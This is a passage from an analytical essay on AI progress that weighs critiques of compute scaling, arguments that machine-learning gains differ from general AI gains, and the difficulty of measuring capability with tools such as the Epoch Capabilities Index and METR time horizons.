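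Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work.) He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much the brain uses doesn't help predict how much a machine would need. Similarly, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to appear once computers can draw 20 watts. How much compute AGI needs depends on the algorithm, and researchers keep finding new ones. Moravec had used a brain estimate in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Cotra's model did let the required compute fall as algorithms improved, but Yudkowsky thought nobody could know the starting figure or how quickly it would fall.

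### How the early forecasts turned out

Carey's bound on the trend was correct. The largest experiment of 2018 had cost about $10 million, and at OpenAI's growth rate the cost would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A small error in Carey's calculation makes these times about 8% too long. Carey assumed that a large technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the size of Amazon's or Google's annual research budget, and would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government, spending 1% of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project, could continue the trend for five or six years. A thousandfold improvement from specialised chips would add three or four more years. The trend therefore had to end between about the start of 2022 and 2028.

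Growth in training compute slowed around 2018, long before anyone reached Carey's spending limits. Carey reports that Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018 that OpenAI expected the earlier pace to continue for another five years. That would have meant a training run about a thousand times the size of GPT-4's by 2023.

Garfinkel was therefore right that the growth was unsustainable. The predicted disappointment is easier to test with the earlier example of a ten-point gain in six years. From AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute of the largest known run rose about 3,000-fold, or 11.6 doublings. At 0.55 points per doubling, that growth would add 6.4 points in almost eight years, about half the earlier annual pace.

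No accepted scale measures both Go programs and language models, so nobody can check this exactly. But few people would say that progress after 2017 was half as fast as before. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and one of the main critics of scaling, wrote that progress in the era of rapid scaling had felt even quicker than in the five years before (*The Scaling Paradox*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, 2025).

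The essay also suggests a reason, though Ord does not apply it to Garfinkel. Almost any intellectual task can be expressed as text, so a model that learns to predict text well becomes better at many tasks at once. AlphaGo Zero's developers used a record amount of compute on a single board game. When the leading developers turned to language, the same amount of compute could produce much more general progress. Garfinkel's calculation assumes that past returns predict future returns, but they predict them poorly when researchers change what they use compute for.

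A later forecast had the same weakness. After the release of GPT-4, a writer named Brian argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI progress was slowing or about to slow. His reasons were that optimising chips for machine learning had already brought its largest gains, and that a model with ten trillion parameters would cost about $30 billion to train. Brian advised economists to assume that AI would stay fairly close to its abilities at the time, and put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 5%. 2043 is still far off, but the advice to economists proved wrong within two years, when language models went from answering exam questions to solving olympiad problems. This happened partly because developers had found a cheaper way to improve the models than adding parameters.

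The threshold argument also had mixed results. By Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed, training runs passed the 18-year figure between GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Assuming steady growth between the two, this happened around the middle of 2022. *On AI and Compute* correctly predicted in March 2019 that it would happen within five years even if the trend slowed.

GPT-4 scored better than about 80% of people on many academic tests but, unlike an 18-year-old, it could not learn a job over several weeks or do anything physical. By 2026, frontier systems had come close enough to AGI that people disagreed about whether they qualified. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord mentions a *Nature* article that argues they already did. Ord would set the bar higher but agrees that the matter is debatable.

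Systems with broad abilities therefore appeared within a few years of compute passing one plausible brain estimate, a closer match than we would expect from Yudkowsky's objection. But the estimates in Carey's post span more than 11 orders of magnitude. Compute growing fivefold a year takes over 16 years to pass them all, so almost any arrival date in that period would have fitted at least one estimate.

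### Ord's restatement

Since 2025, Ord has made the most detailed case that compute brings low returns. *The Scaling Paradox* starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first model trained to reason at length. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, rises with the logarithm of compute, as in Altman's rule, so each equal gain in accuracy requires many times more compute. GPT-3 was a clear advance on GPT-2, and GPT-4 on GPT-3, but each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before it.

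Ord also uses the 2020 scaling laws, in which loss falls in proportion to compute^−0.05. Halving the loss then takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, halving the reducible loss takes 90 times as much. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2020 law has no separate term for the irreducible loss. Under the later formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss. Much of what Ord describes as extreme inefficiency is therefore a property of text rather than a fault of the models.

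The phrase "diminishing returns" can cause similar confusion. In Ord's sense, returns have diminished ever since researchers first measured scaling laws. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern uses the phrase for results that are worse than the known laws predict, which would be news. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that many people first dismissed GPT-3 as a colossal waste because it was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 but brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. Those gains were roughly in line with the scaling laws, and the later success of larger models showed that the moderate scores had been a poor guide to the value of such models.

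Ord's argument is stronger for reinforcement learning. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares two ways to raise a reasoning model's score on the AIME from about 20% to 80%. One is to let the model write longer answers, which takes about 100 times the inference compute. The other is to do more reinforcement learning, which takes about 10,000 times the compute previously used for that stage of training. Reinforcement learning therefore needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain.

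Two earlier studies estimated that increasing training compute 100-fold, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same improvement, matching one generation takes a millionfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute.

Developers could manage the early increases in reinforcement-learning compute because they started from very little. If reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% of a model's pretraining compute, total training compute rises by only about 9%. By July 2025, xAI's chart suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Another tenfold increase from there multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by almost ten. Ord estimated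 that another millionfold increase would require replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before reinforcement learning stopped providing gains for little extra compute.

The evidence for these ratios is limited. Ord had training curves for only two models, both from OpenAI and both tested on the AIME, and inferred the rest from comparisons between later models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with much of the analysis but calls the data on reinforcement learning thin. It adds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, so a high cost today may not last.

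*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the field has twice found a new way to use compute when an old one was running out, and may do so again. Even if it doesn't, the author expects better algorithms to raise effective compute about threefold a year and better chips about 1.4-fold. Together these would give a tenfold increase every 1.6 years with no growth in AI's share of the economy. If that is right, the slowdown Garfinkel feared would be much milder, because progress would not have to fall back to the pace of Moore's law.

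The change from pretraining to reasoning fits this reply. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that training for reasoning offered gains comparable to those from larger models for a tiny fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was not dead but on hold until the returns on reasoning fell to the same level. Developers may pause one kind of scaling only because they have found a better use for the money.

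Ord accepts that new methods may keep arriving. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), from February 2026, Ord forecast that AI progress would slow a little that year and appreciably in 2027 or later. Ord expected the contribution of compute scaling to AI progress to roughly halve. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose steadily up to November 2026, but this is compatible with both the forecast and its opposite, so testing the forecast will require later data.

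Some of the limits Ord has in mind are practical. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI argues that investors will prefer to increase compute in stages, checking the results each time, and that larger projects take longer to build. The supply of text is another constraint. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, calculates that an efficient model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Grok 4's compute, could need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a very large archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including poor-quality text.

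Companies may still profit from buying more compute even if the technical returns are low. OpenAI has published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple each year, and it presents compute as a cause of the revenue. In the same discussion, Ord suspected that it was mostly revenue that determined how much compute OpenAI could buy. Tripling compute lowers the loss by only about 5% under the 2020 law, and Ord saw no reason why such a small improvement should triple sales. But he thinks economic value may grow much faster than measured quality, which would explain why companies keep paying for more compute.

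By autumn 2026, developers were also running many AI agents at once on a single task. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised Ord's analysis of these "swarms" in the newsletter *Import AI 475* (2026). Using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens, because the agents interfere with one another. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total to match one agent, but could finish in half the time. The futurist Ramez Naam also doubts that swarms will bring dramatic gains, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). But Ord had hoped the return from extra agents would be even lower, because the measured return is high enough to make a runaway acceleration of AI research more likely.

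### When smaller models win

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI, disputes the idea that more compute reliably produces better models. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether bigger is always better. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argued that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. The essay's main evidence is that small recent models regularly beat much larger old ones. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 outperforms Falcon 180B. According to Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Cohere's Aya 23 outperforms BLOOM with only 4.5% as many parameters.

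Parameter counts make the contrast look larger than it is. Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama 3, but its developers trained it on about 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion. By the usual rule, training took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for the small Llama, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Better data and methods could plausibly make up for a difference of that size.

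Comparisons between models of different ages also show the value of newer methods more than that of compute. Meta also trained a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 with more than 50 times the compute of the small Llama 3, and it is much stronger. Hooker's evidence is a good reason not to rank models from different years or developers by compute alone, but it does not show that a developer with up-to-date methods gains little from using more compute.

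The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University projected that a billion-dollar version of one model would reach a pass rate of only about 80% on a benchmark, and a trillion-dollar version 90%. People had already exceeded both figures by using existing models more inventively. By that projection, spending a thousand times as much would halve the failures, which might be a poor return for a chatbot but an excellent one for a system whose mistakes are very expensive.

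Powerful AI need not be far away even if returns are low. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

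## The case that gains in machine learning are not equal gains in AI

Garfinkel, Ord and Hooker question how much capability developers gain from more compute. Other critics accept that machine-learning systems are improving fast, but doubt that AI as a whole improves with them. They argue that a program can get much better at the tasks researchers measure without bringing AI much closer to the range and flexibility of human thought.

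### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI researchers' forecasts from the 1960s onwards. His *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) describes a mistake that the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named the first-step fallacy. People who make it assume that the earliest programs put the field on a continuum that ends in AI, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as ...". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

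The monkey does get closer to the Moon with each taller tree, and a chart of its record height would keep rising. But the chart can't be extrapolated to a Moon landing, because that takes a rocket, and climbing trees doesn't help anyone build one. Dreyfus could therefore accept that programs were improving and still deny that the improvements would add up to general intelligence. He thought common sense was the obstacle that researchers kept meeting. For example, the experts who wrote rules for the expert systems of the 1980s relied on everyday knowledge they never thought to write down, and the programs failed when a case fell outside the rules.

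An analogy can't show whether a particular success is a step toward AI. Critics need a reason to think the skills machines have gained so far are the wrong kind.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, offers several such reasons in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where she set out to explain why AI researchers so often predict too much progress. In 1960 Herbert Simon expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, and in the 2010s several carmakers promised self-driving cars by 2020. Mitchell traces such forecasts to four fallacies. The first is Dreyfus's, which people repeated about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz-playing system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3.

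The second fallacy is to assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for machines as for people. Moravec, whose brain estimate Carey used, had observed that intelligence tests and board games were easier for computers than the perception and movement of a one-year-old. When DeepMind's researchers called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", the psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine, because players have to act, use language and work out what other people are thinking. If this is right, tests made of problems that people find difficult will overstate AI's progress.

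Mitchell's third fallacy is about names. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", and suggested that they use "G0034" instead and then try to convince someone that the code understood anything. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of benchmarks. Tests of "reading comprehension" and "language understanding" covered only a narrow version of each skill, and some programs passed them by using statistical patterns that happened to lead to the right answer. Yet when programs beat the human scores on these tests, newspapers reported that computers were getting better than people at reading.

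The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Forecasts based on the brain's computing speed depend on this assumption. Mitchell cites research on embodied cognition, the theory that people's abstract ideas grow out of perception, movement and emotion. If that theory is right, a machine with as much compute as a brain might still lack something essential. The roboticist Rodney Brooks suspects that cheap computation hid the problem. He thinks researchers stayed on the wrong path because "Moore's law just kept feeding us" and they mistook each gain for progress.

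Later progress has weakened part of this case. In 2021 Mitchell counted conversation among the hardest things for machines, but within two years chatbots could converse fluently on almost any subject. Moravec's observation has held up better for physical tasks. For example, robots still mostly failed at household jobs in 2025. Researchers also disagree about whether AI needs a body. A chapter of AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge its readers already share, and that an agent can only get this knowledge by acting in the world. But the chapter also says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect, and that there is no fundamental obstacle to building robots with human-level abilities.

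### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, drew the distinction between narrow and general ability more exactly. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking three other things into account:

- priors, meaning what the system knows before it starts, including anything its developers built in
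- experience, meaning how much practice or data it gets
- generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the situations in the final test differ from those it practised on.

Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same ten hours of practice at a set of unfamiliar tasks. The one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. If one of them had 10,000 hours instead, its higher score would be little evidence that it was more intelligent.

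A chess champion's skill is good evidence of intelligence because nobody is born knowing chess, and a person who learned it so well could have learned many other things. We can't make the same inference about a program, because its developers can give it the skill by writing their own knowledge of the task into it or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

Chollet illustrates how data increases skill with a program that is little more than a lookup table. It stores situations with the right response to each, and answers a new situation with the response for the most similar one stored. Suppose a video game has a million kinds of situation, and one stored example is enough to handle each kind. The program can handle 1% of the game with 10,000 well-chosen examples, half of it with 500,000, and all of it perfectly with a million. Each example covers only one kind of situation, however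 many the program has stored, but a chart of scores against data would make the program seem steadily more intelligent. If the game's rules changed, it would have to start again.

Training compute often rises because developers give a model more examples or more practice. On Chollet's definition of intelligence, a better score after such an increase might mean that the system learns better or only that it has practised more, and a chart of compute doesn't show which.

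Chollet also ranks systems by how much novelty they can handle. A program with local generalisation copes with new examples of a familiar task, such as new photographs of cats and dogs. One with broad generalisation copes with unforeseen situations across a whole field of activity, such as driving anywhere or making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. People go further and take on new kinds of task. In 2019 Chollet placed deep learning at the local level. One example was OpenAI Five, which beat top Dota 2 players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably.

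*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a short dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently. Chollet offers that definition as a useful guide for research and does not claim that it covers everything people mean by the word.

A more serious, practical difficulty is that an employer who needs tax returns done cares whether a system does them well, not how many examples it needed. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when a particular task is the whole aim, but not when a system must handle situations nobody planned for. How much the distinction matters therefore depends on how much human work developers can cover with data in advance.

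### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, at the top of OpenAI's 2018 chart, shows that a system can use a great deal of compute without being general. It learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, given only the rules, and won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. With that compute, DeepMind produced the strongest Go program in the world, so for this one skill more compute did lead to better machine learning.

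AlphaGo Zero's gains in Go were not equal gains in AI as a whole. Its network took in the positions of the stones on a 19-by-19 board and output a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass), along with an estimate of who would win. It could not take a sentence, a photograph or even a chess position as input. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, mastered chess and shogi as well as Go, but the researchers had to train a separate network for each game.

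According to OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero took about 20,000 times as much compute to train as the original Transformer, a translation system from the same year. The Transformer has mattered more for general-purpose AI, so ranking the two by compute would have given the wrong order of importance.

AlphaGo Zero's finished network, which is what Chollet calls a skill program, could only play Go. The training method, the part that learns, was more general. In 2019 Chollet knew of no use for it outside board games, but DeepMind soon found some. In 2022 its AlphaTensor adapted AlphaZero to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, after the researchers recast the problem as a single-player game. In 2024 AlphaProof combined similar training with a language model to prove olympiad problems. Dreyfus's comparison to a monkey therefore fits the program but is too harsh for the method. But both later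 systems worked in fields where a computer can check every result exactly, as it can in Go.

### Several projects under one name

Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to treating "AI" as one thing that can advance at one rate. His 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* distinguishes three projects. Human-imitative AI tries to reproduce human abilities in a machine. Intelligence augmentation builds tools that extend what people can do, such as search engines. Intelligent infrastructure connects data, computers and physical things into systems that support a whole society, for example in transport or medicine.

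A gain in one project need not help the others. A search engine can improve without becoming more like a person, and a program that imitates a person well may be of little use for managing a hospital's records. In a passage reproduced by Digital Scholarship, Jordan accepted that machine learning had done well in vision, speech and games, all linked to human-imitative AI, but called success there "limited". Equitable Growth's *We call them “AI”, but that confuses and distracts us* quotes Jordan's complaint that the idea of a rival intelligence in silicon distracts people from combining computers and humans well.

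Jordan wrote before GPT-3, and the boundaries between the projects are less clear now that one language model can both imitate a human conversation partner and serve as a tool for programmers. But Jordan's point still applies to forecasts. Someone who predicts rapid progress in AI should say which project they mean.

### Who holds the view now

AAAI surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, so people from the companies that train the largest models made up a small share of the sample. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% is probably a share of only some of the 475. Just over 55%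 answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and embodiment.

The question was also narrow. Someone who thinks that scaling will bring AI 90% of the way to AGI, and that the rest needs a new idea, would answer "unlikely" but could still regard gains in machine learning as gains in AI. The panel's list of what is missing gives a better idea of the doubts. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, it includes long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, and causal reasoning.

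Another of the survey's results already looks doubtful. About 62% of respondents thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic and rules. A few months after AAAI published the report, Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary language.

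Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, remains among the best-known critics of language models. LeCun left Meta after 12 years there and founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun called the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". In November LeCun repeated a calculation meant to show why text is not enough, as reported in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news story:

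- A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100.
- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, which comes to 115 terabytes.

So a small child has already seen as much data as the largest models have read, all of it about the physical world. But bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can get from data. Two glimpses of the same room are nearly identical, whereas people have already selected what they thought worth writing down. Children born blind also develop human intelligence without any of that visual data. The calculation does support the more modest conclusion that children and models each learn mainly what their data contains. A four-year-old can find a toy in a messy room but can't do algebra, while a language model's strengths are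 the reverse.

In October 2026, LeCun conceded that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He argued that a gap remains in physical tasks, since a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, or a robot that does new tasks without training.

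LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen after an action. AMI Labs uses a design called JEPA, which learns an abstract summary of a video and predicts how the summary will change, leaving out unpredictable details. Its models can already flag physically impossible events, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. These models are also neural networks, so LeCun objects to only one branch of machine learning.

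In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models are the wrong starting point, although many people cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* in support of them. He said that they imitate what people write, have no goals in the world and do not learn from the results of their own actions. He would put the compute into systems that keep learning from experience for as long as they run.

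Marcus goes further and has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods. In November 2026 Marcus was writing mostly about money and reliability. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, points to high training costs, falling prices and studies that found little return for businesses. Marcus accepts that the models may be improving but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the investment. This is a weaker claim about the technology than the argument for symbolic methods, because a company can lose money on a system that gets more capable every year.

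### The reply from general-purpose models

Most of these arguments date from when each AI system did one kind of job, as all 15 on OpenAI's chart did. A current language model uses one set of parameters to translate, write software, explain a contract and solve olympiad problems. Improving the model often improves all of these abilities at once. The analogy of a monkey climbing a taller tree fits these models poorly, because the monkey gets no better at anything else.

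The models can also pick up some new tasks without further training. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, reported that the model could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. A user can invent a notation, explain it in a paragraph and have a current model use it straight away. This is the skill acquisition from very little experience that Chollet asked for. A system designed only to predict text gained this ability as developers made it larger.

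Language models are also useful as parts of other systems. AlphaProof started from one, and AAAI's panel describes good work on adapting them to write plans for robots. If earlier programs failed because they lacked common sense, language models have removed at least part of that obstacle, because they can answer most everyday questions about kitchens, families and money.

Critics can answer that a system can have many skills without being general. Chollet made this point about collections of language tests in 2019. If developers know all the tasks in advance, they can prepare a system for each of them, and testing it on a hundred tasks then measures the same thing as testing it on one. Training on most of the public internet gives a model practice at something close to nearly every task that people write about. The model may be a very large version of the lookup table, with so many entries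 that gaps seldom show.

Describing a model as a literal table is too strong, because a table could not follow an invented notation. But it is hard to rule out the weaker claim that models adapt well near their training data and badly far from it. The gap between narrow and general systems has therefore shrunk for tasks that people can do with text, but it is much less clear that it has shrunk for physical work or for jobs that take several months to learn.

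### What would prove each side wrong

Dreyfus and Mitchell would be wrong about language models if developers reached human-level performance across unfamiliar and physical tasks by extending present methods. But it is hard to agree on what counts as an extension. Reasoning models, for example, use reinforcement learning on a scale few people expected in 2023, and a critic could call them a new idea while a supporter called them more of the same. A bet on this question would need to specify beforehand which changes count as new.

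Chollet argued that high scores alone would not show that deep learning generalises well. Researchers would have to test systems on tasks that neither the systems nor their developers had seen, and account for each system's built-in knowledge and practice. Chollet built ARC, a set of visual puzzles, for this purpose. If deep-learning systems learned such tasks with about as little practice as people need, his 2019 judgement that the technology generalises poorly would be wrong, though his definition of intelligence could still stand.

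LeCun's claim is about text alone, so a model that learned only from text and then controlled a robot well in unfamiliar houses would refute it. The success of frontier models would not refute it, because their developers now also train them on images and other data. His proposal to use world models instead would fail if they got no better at physical tasks than the systems they are supposed to replace.

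The case for general-purpose models would also be weaker if they kept improving in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but hardly improved at work that nobody had turned into training exercises, and if they needed a large supply of new examples to become good at each new field. Such models would resemble a collection of AlphaGo Zeros that share one set of parameters, and their average score would mostly reflect how many fields their developers had paid to cover.

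## Whether capability has a scale on which growth can be measured

To say that capability has grown as fast as compute, we need a unit for each. Compute has one, the FLOP. Researchers measure capability on several scales, but they disagree about whether one point, or one doubling, represents the same improvement at the top of any of them as at the bottom.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification of scales in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Places in a race show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not by how much. An interval scale has equal steps, so people can compare differences. On the Celsius scale, the rise from 20 to 30 degrees is half the rise from 100 to 120. But zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as those for length, duration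 or compute, has equal steps and a true zero, so one amount can be twice another.

Common claims about AI progress require different kinds of scale. Saying that a new model is better than the old one requires only that the two can be ranked. Altman's rule that each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence requires a scale with equal intervals, as does any claim that progress has sped up or slowed down. The claim that capability grows fivefold a year, like compute, requires a ratio scale, meaning one with a true zero.

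In *General capability* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI supports claims about the size of a gain. Lewis points out that such claims depend on two links, one from the score to what the test measures and one from that to what people care about. The first link is sound for running, since someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. The second fails when running speed is used to measure footballers, because speed helps them but running 10% faster doesn't make a player 10% better at football.

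### Benchmark scores

The number of right answers on a test is measured on a ratio scale, since 40 is twice as many as 20. But people usually use a score to judge the ability behind it. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but probably not "50% better".

Suppose a model's score rises from 90% to 95%. It now gives about 6% more right answers and half as many wrong ones, and its odds of being right have risen from 9:1 to 19:1. All three descriptions are correct, and the test can't show which of them measures the gain in ability.

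Benchmarks also have floors and ceilings. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 and its much weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense. Most benchmarks can separate the best models for only a few years, and some for only a few months.

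### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is an attempt to get round this problem by joining many benchmarks into one long scale. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, based the method on item response theory, which exam designers use to rate test-takers and questions together. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α is the benchmark's slope, which is steep when its questions are all about equally hard. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

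Working backwards from a score gives the distance between the model and the benchmark:

C − D = ln(score/(1 − score))/α

Lewis gives an example with two models and one benchmark, whose slope we can take as 1:

- The first model scores 88%. ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, so it stands two units above the benchmark.
- The second scores 27%. ln(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so it stands one unit below.

The models are therefore three units apart. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

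Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a program has to estimate them together with the capabilities. Ho and colleagues gave it 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and it searched for the values that reproduced those scores most closely. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing, but the method can still compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link them through shared benchmarks.

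The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the model fits the scores equally well. Doubling all of them and halving the slopes doesn't change the fit either. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI later stretched and shifted the scale for its public index, where GPT-5 scores about 150. The ECI therefore can't be a ratio scale, and a model at 150 is not 50% more capable than one at 100.

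Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record of 169. At the rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, the five-point gap equals about four months of progress. Bogaart and colleagues note that the new record is above the trend but is a single data point.

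Epoch AI revised the calculation at about the same time. The old method found the single set of values that best fitted the scores. The new one is Bayesian: it starts from a range of plausible values and works out how probable each one is given the scores. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI made the change to get better-justified uncertainty ranges and to compare models directly. For example, Epoch AI now gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, the revision moved scores by only about one point on average.

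Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new method has a weakness at the top of each benchmark. A logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability, and the analyst has to replace it with a slightly lower score. The capability estimate depends heavily on which score the analyst picks. With a slope of 1, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the benchmark, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

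### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by how long tasks take humans. David Rein, a METR researcher, says in the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) that the team wanted a vertical axis for a chart of AI progress over many years. Until then, people had compared the easy benchmarks of 2017 with the hard ones of 2025 and judged the difference for themselves.

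METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
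3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

We can write the curve as P(success) = σ(α(ln h − ln t)), where t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. If α is 1, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a two-hour horizon then has 4-to-1 odds, or an 80% chance, of completing a half-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

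The shortest tasks take people a few seconds. One is to pick out which of several files is likely to contain a password, which GPT-2 could do in 2019. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an expert a few minutes. One of the longest tasks, repairing a scrambled part of a neural network, takes about eight hours. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, partly because METR worries most about risks from AI in these fields and partly because a program can check the results.

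The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work on its own, and models usually finish much faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

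Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, questioned whether the time a task takes measures its difficulty. He said that solving a simple differential equation may take someone who knows how no longer than multiplying two-digit numbers by hand, but the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. Models could already solve olympiad problems while failing at ordinary jobs with many steps, and Rein hopes that task length reflects something closer to the number of actions a job requires.

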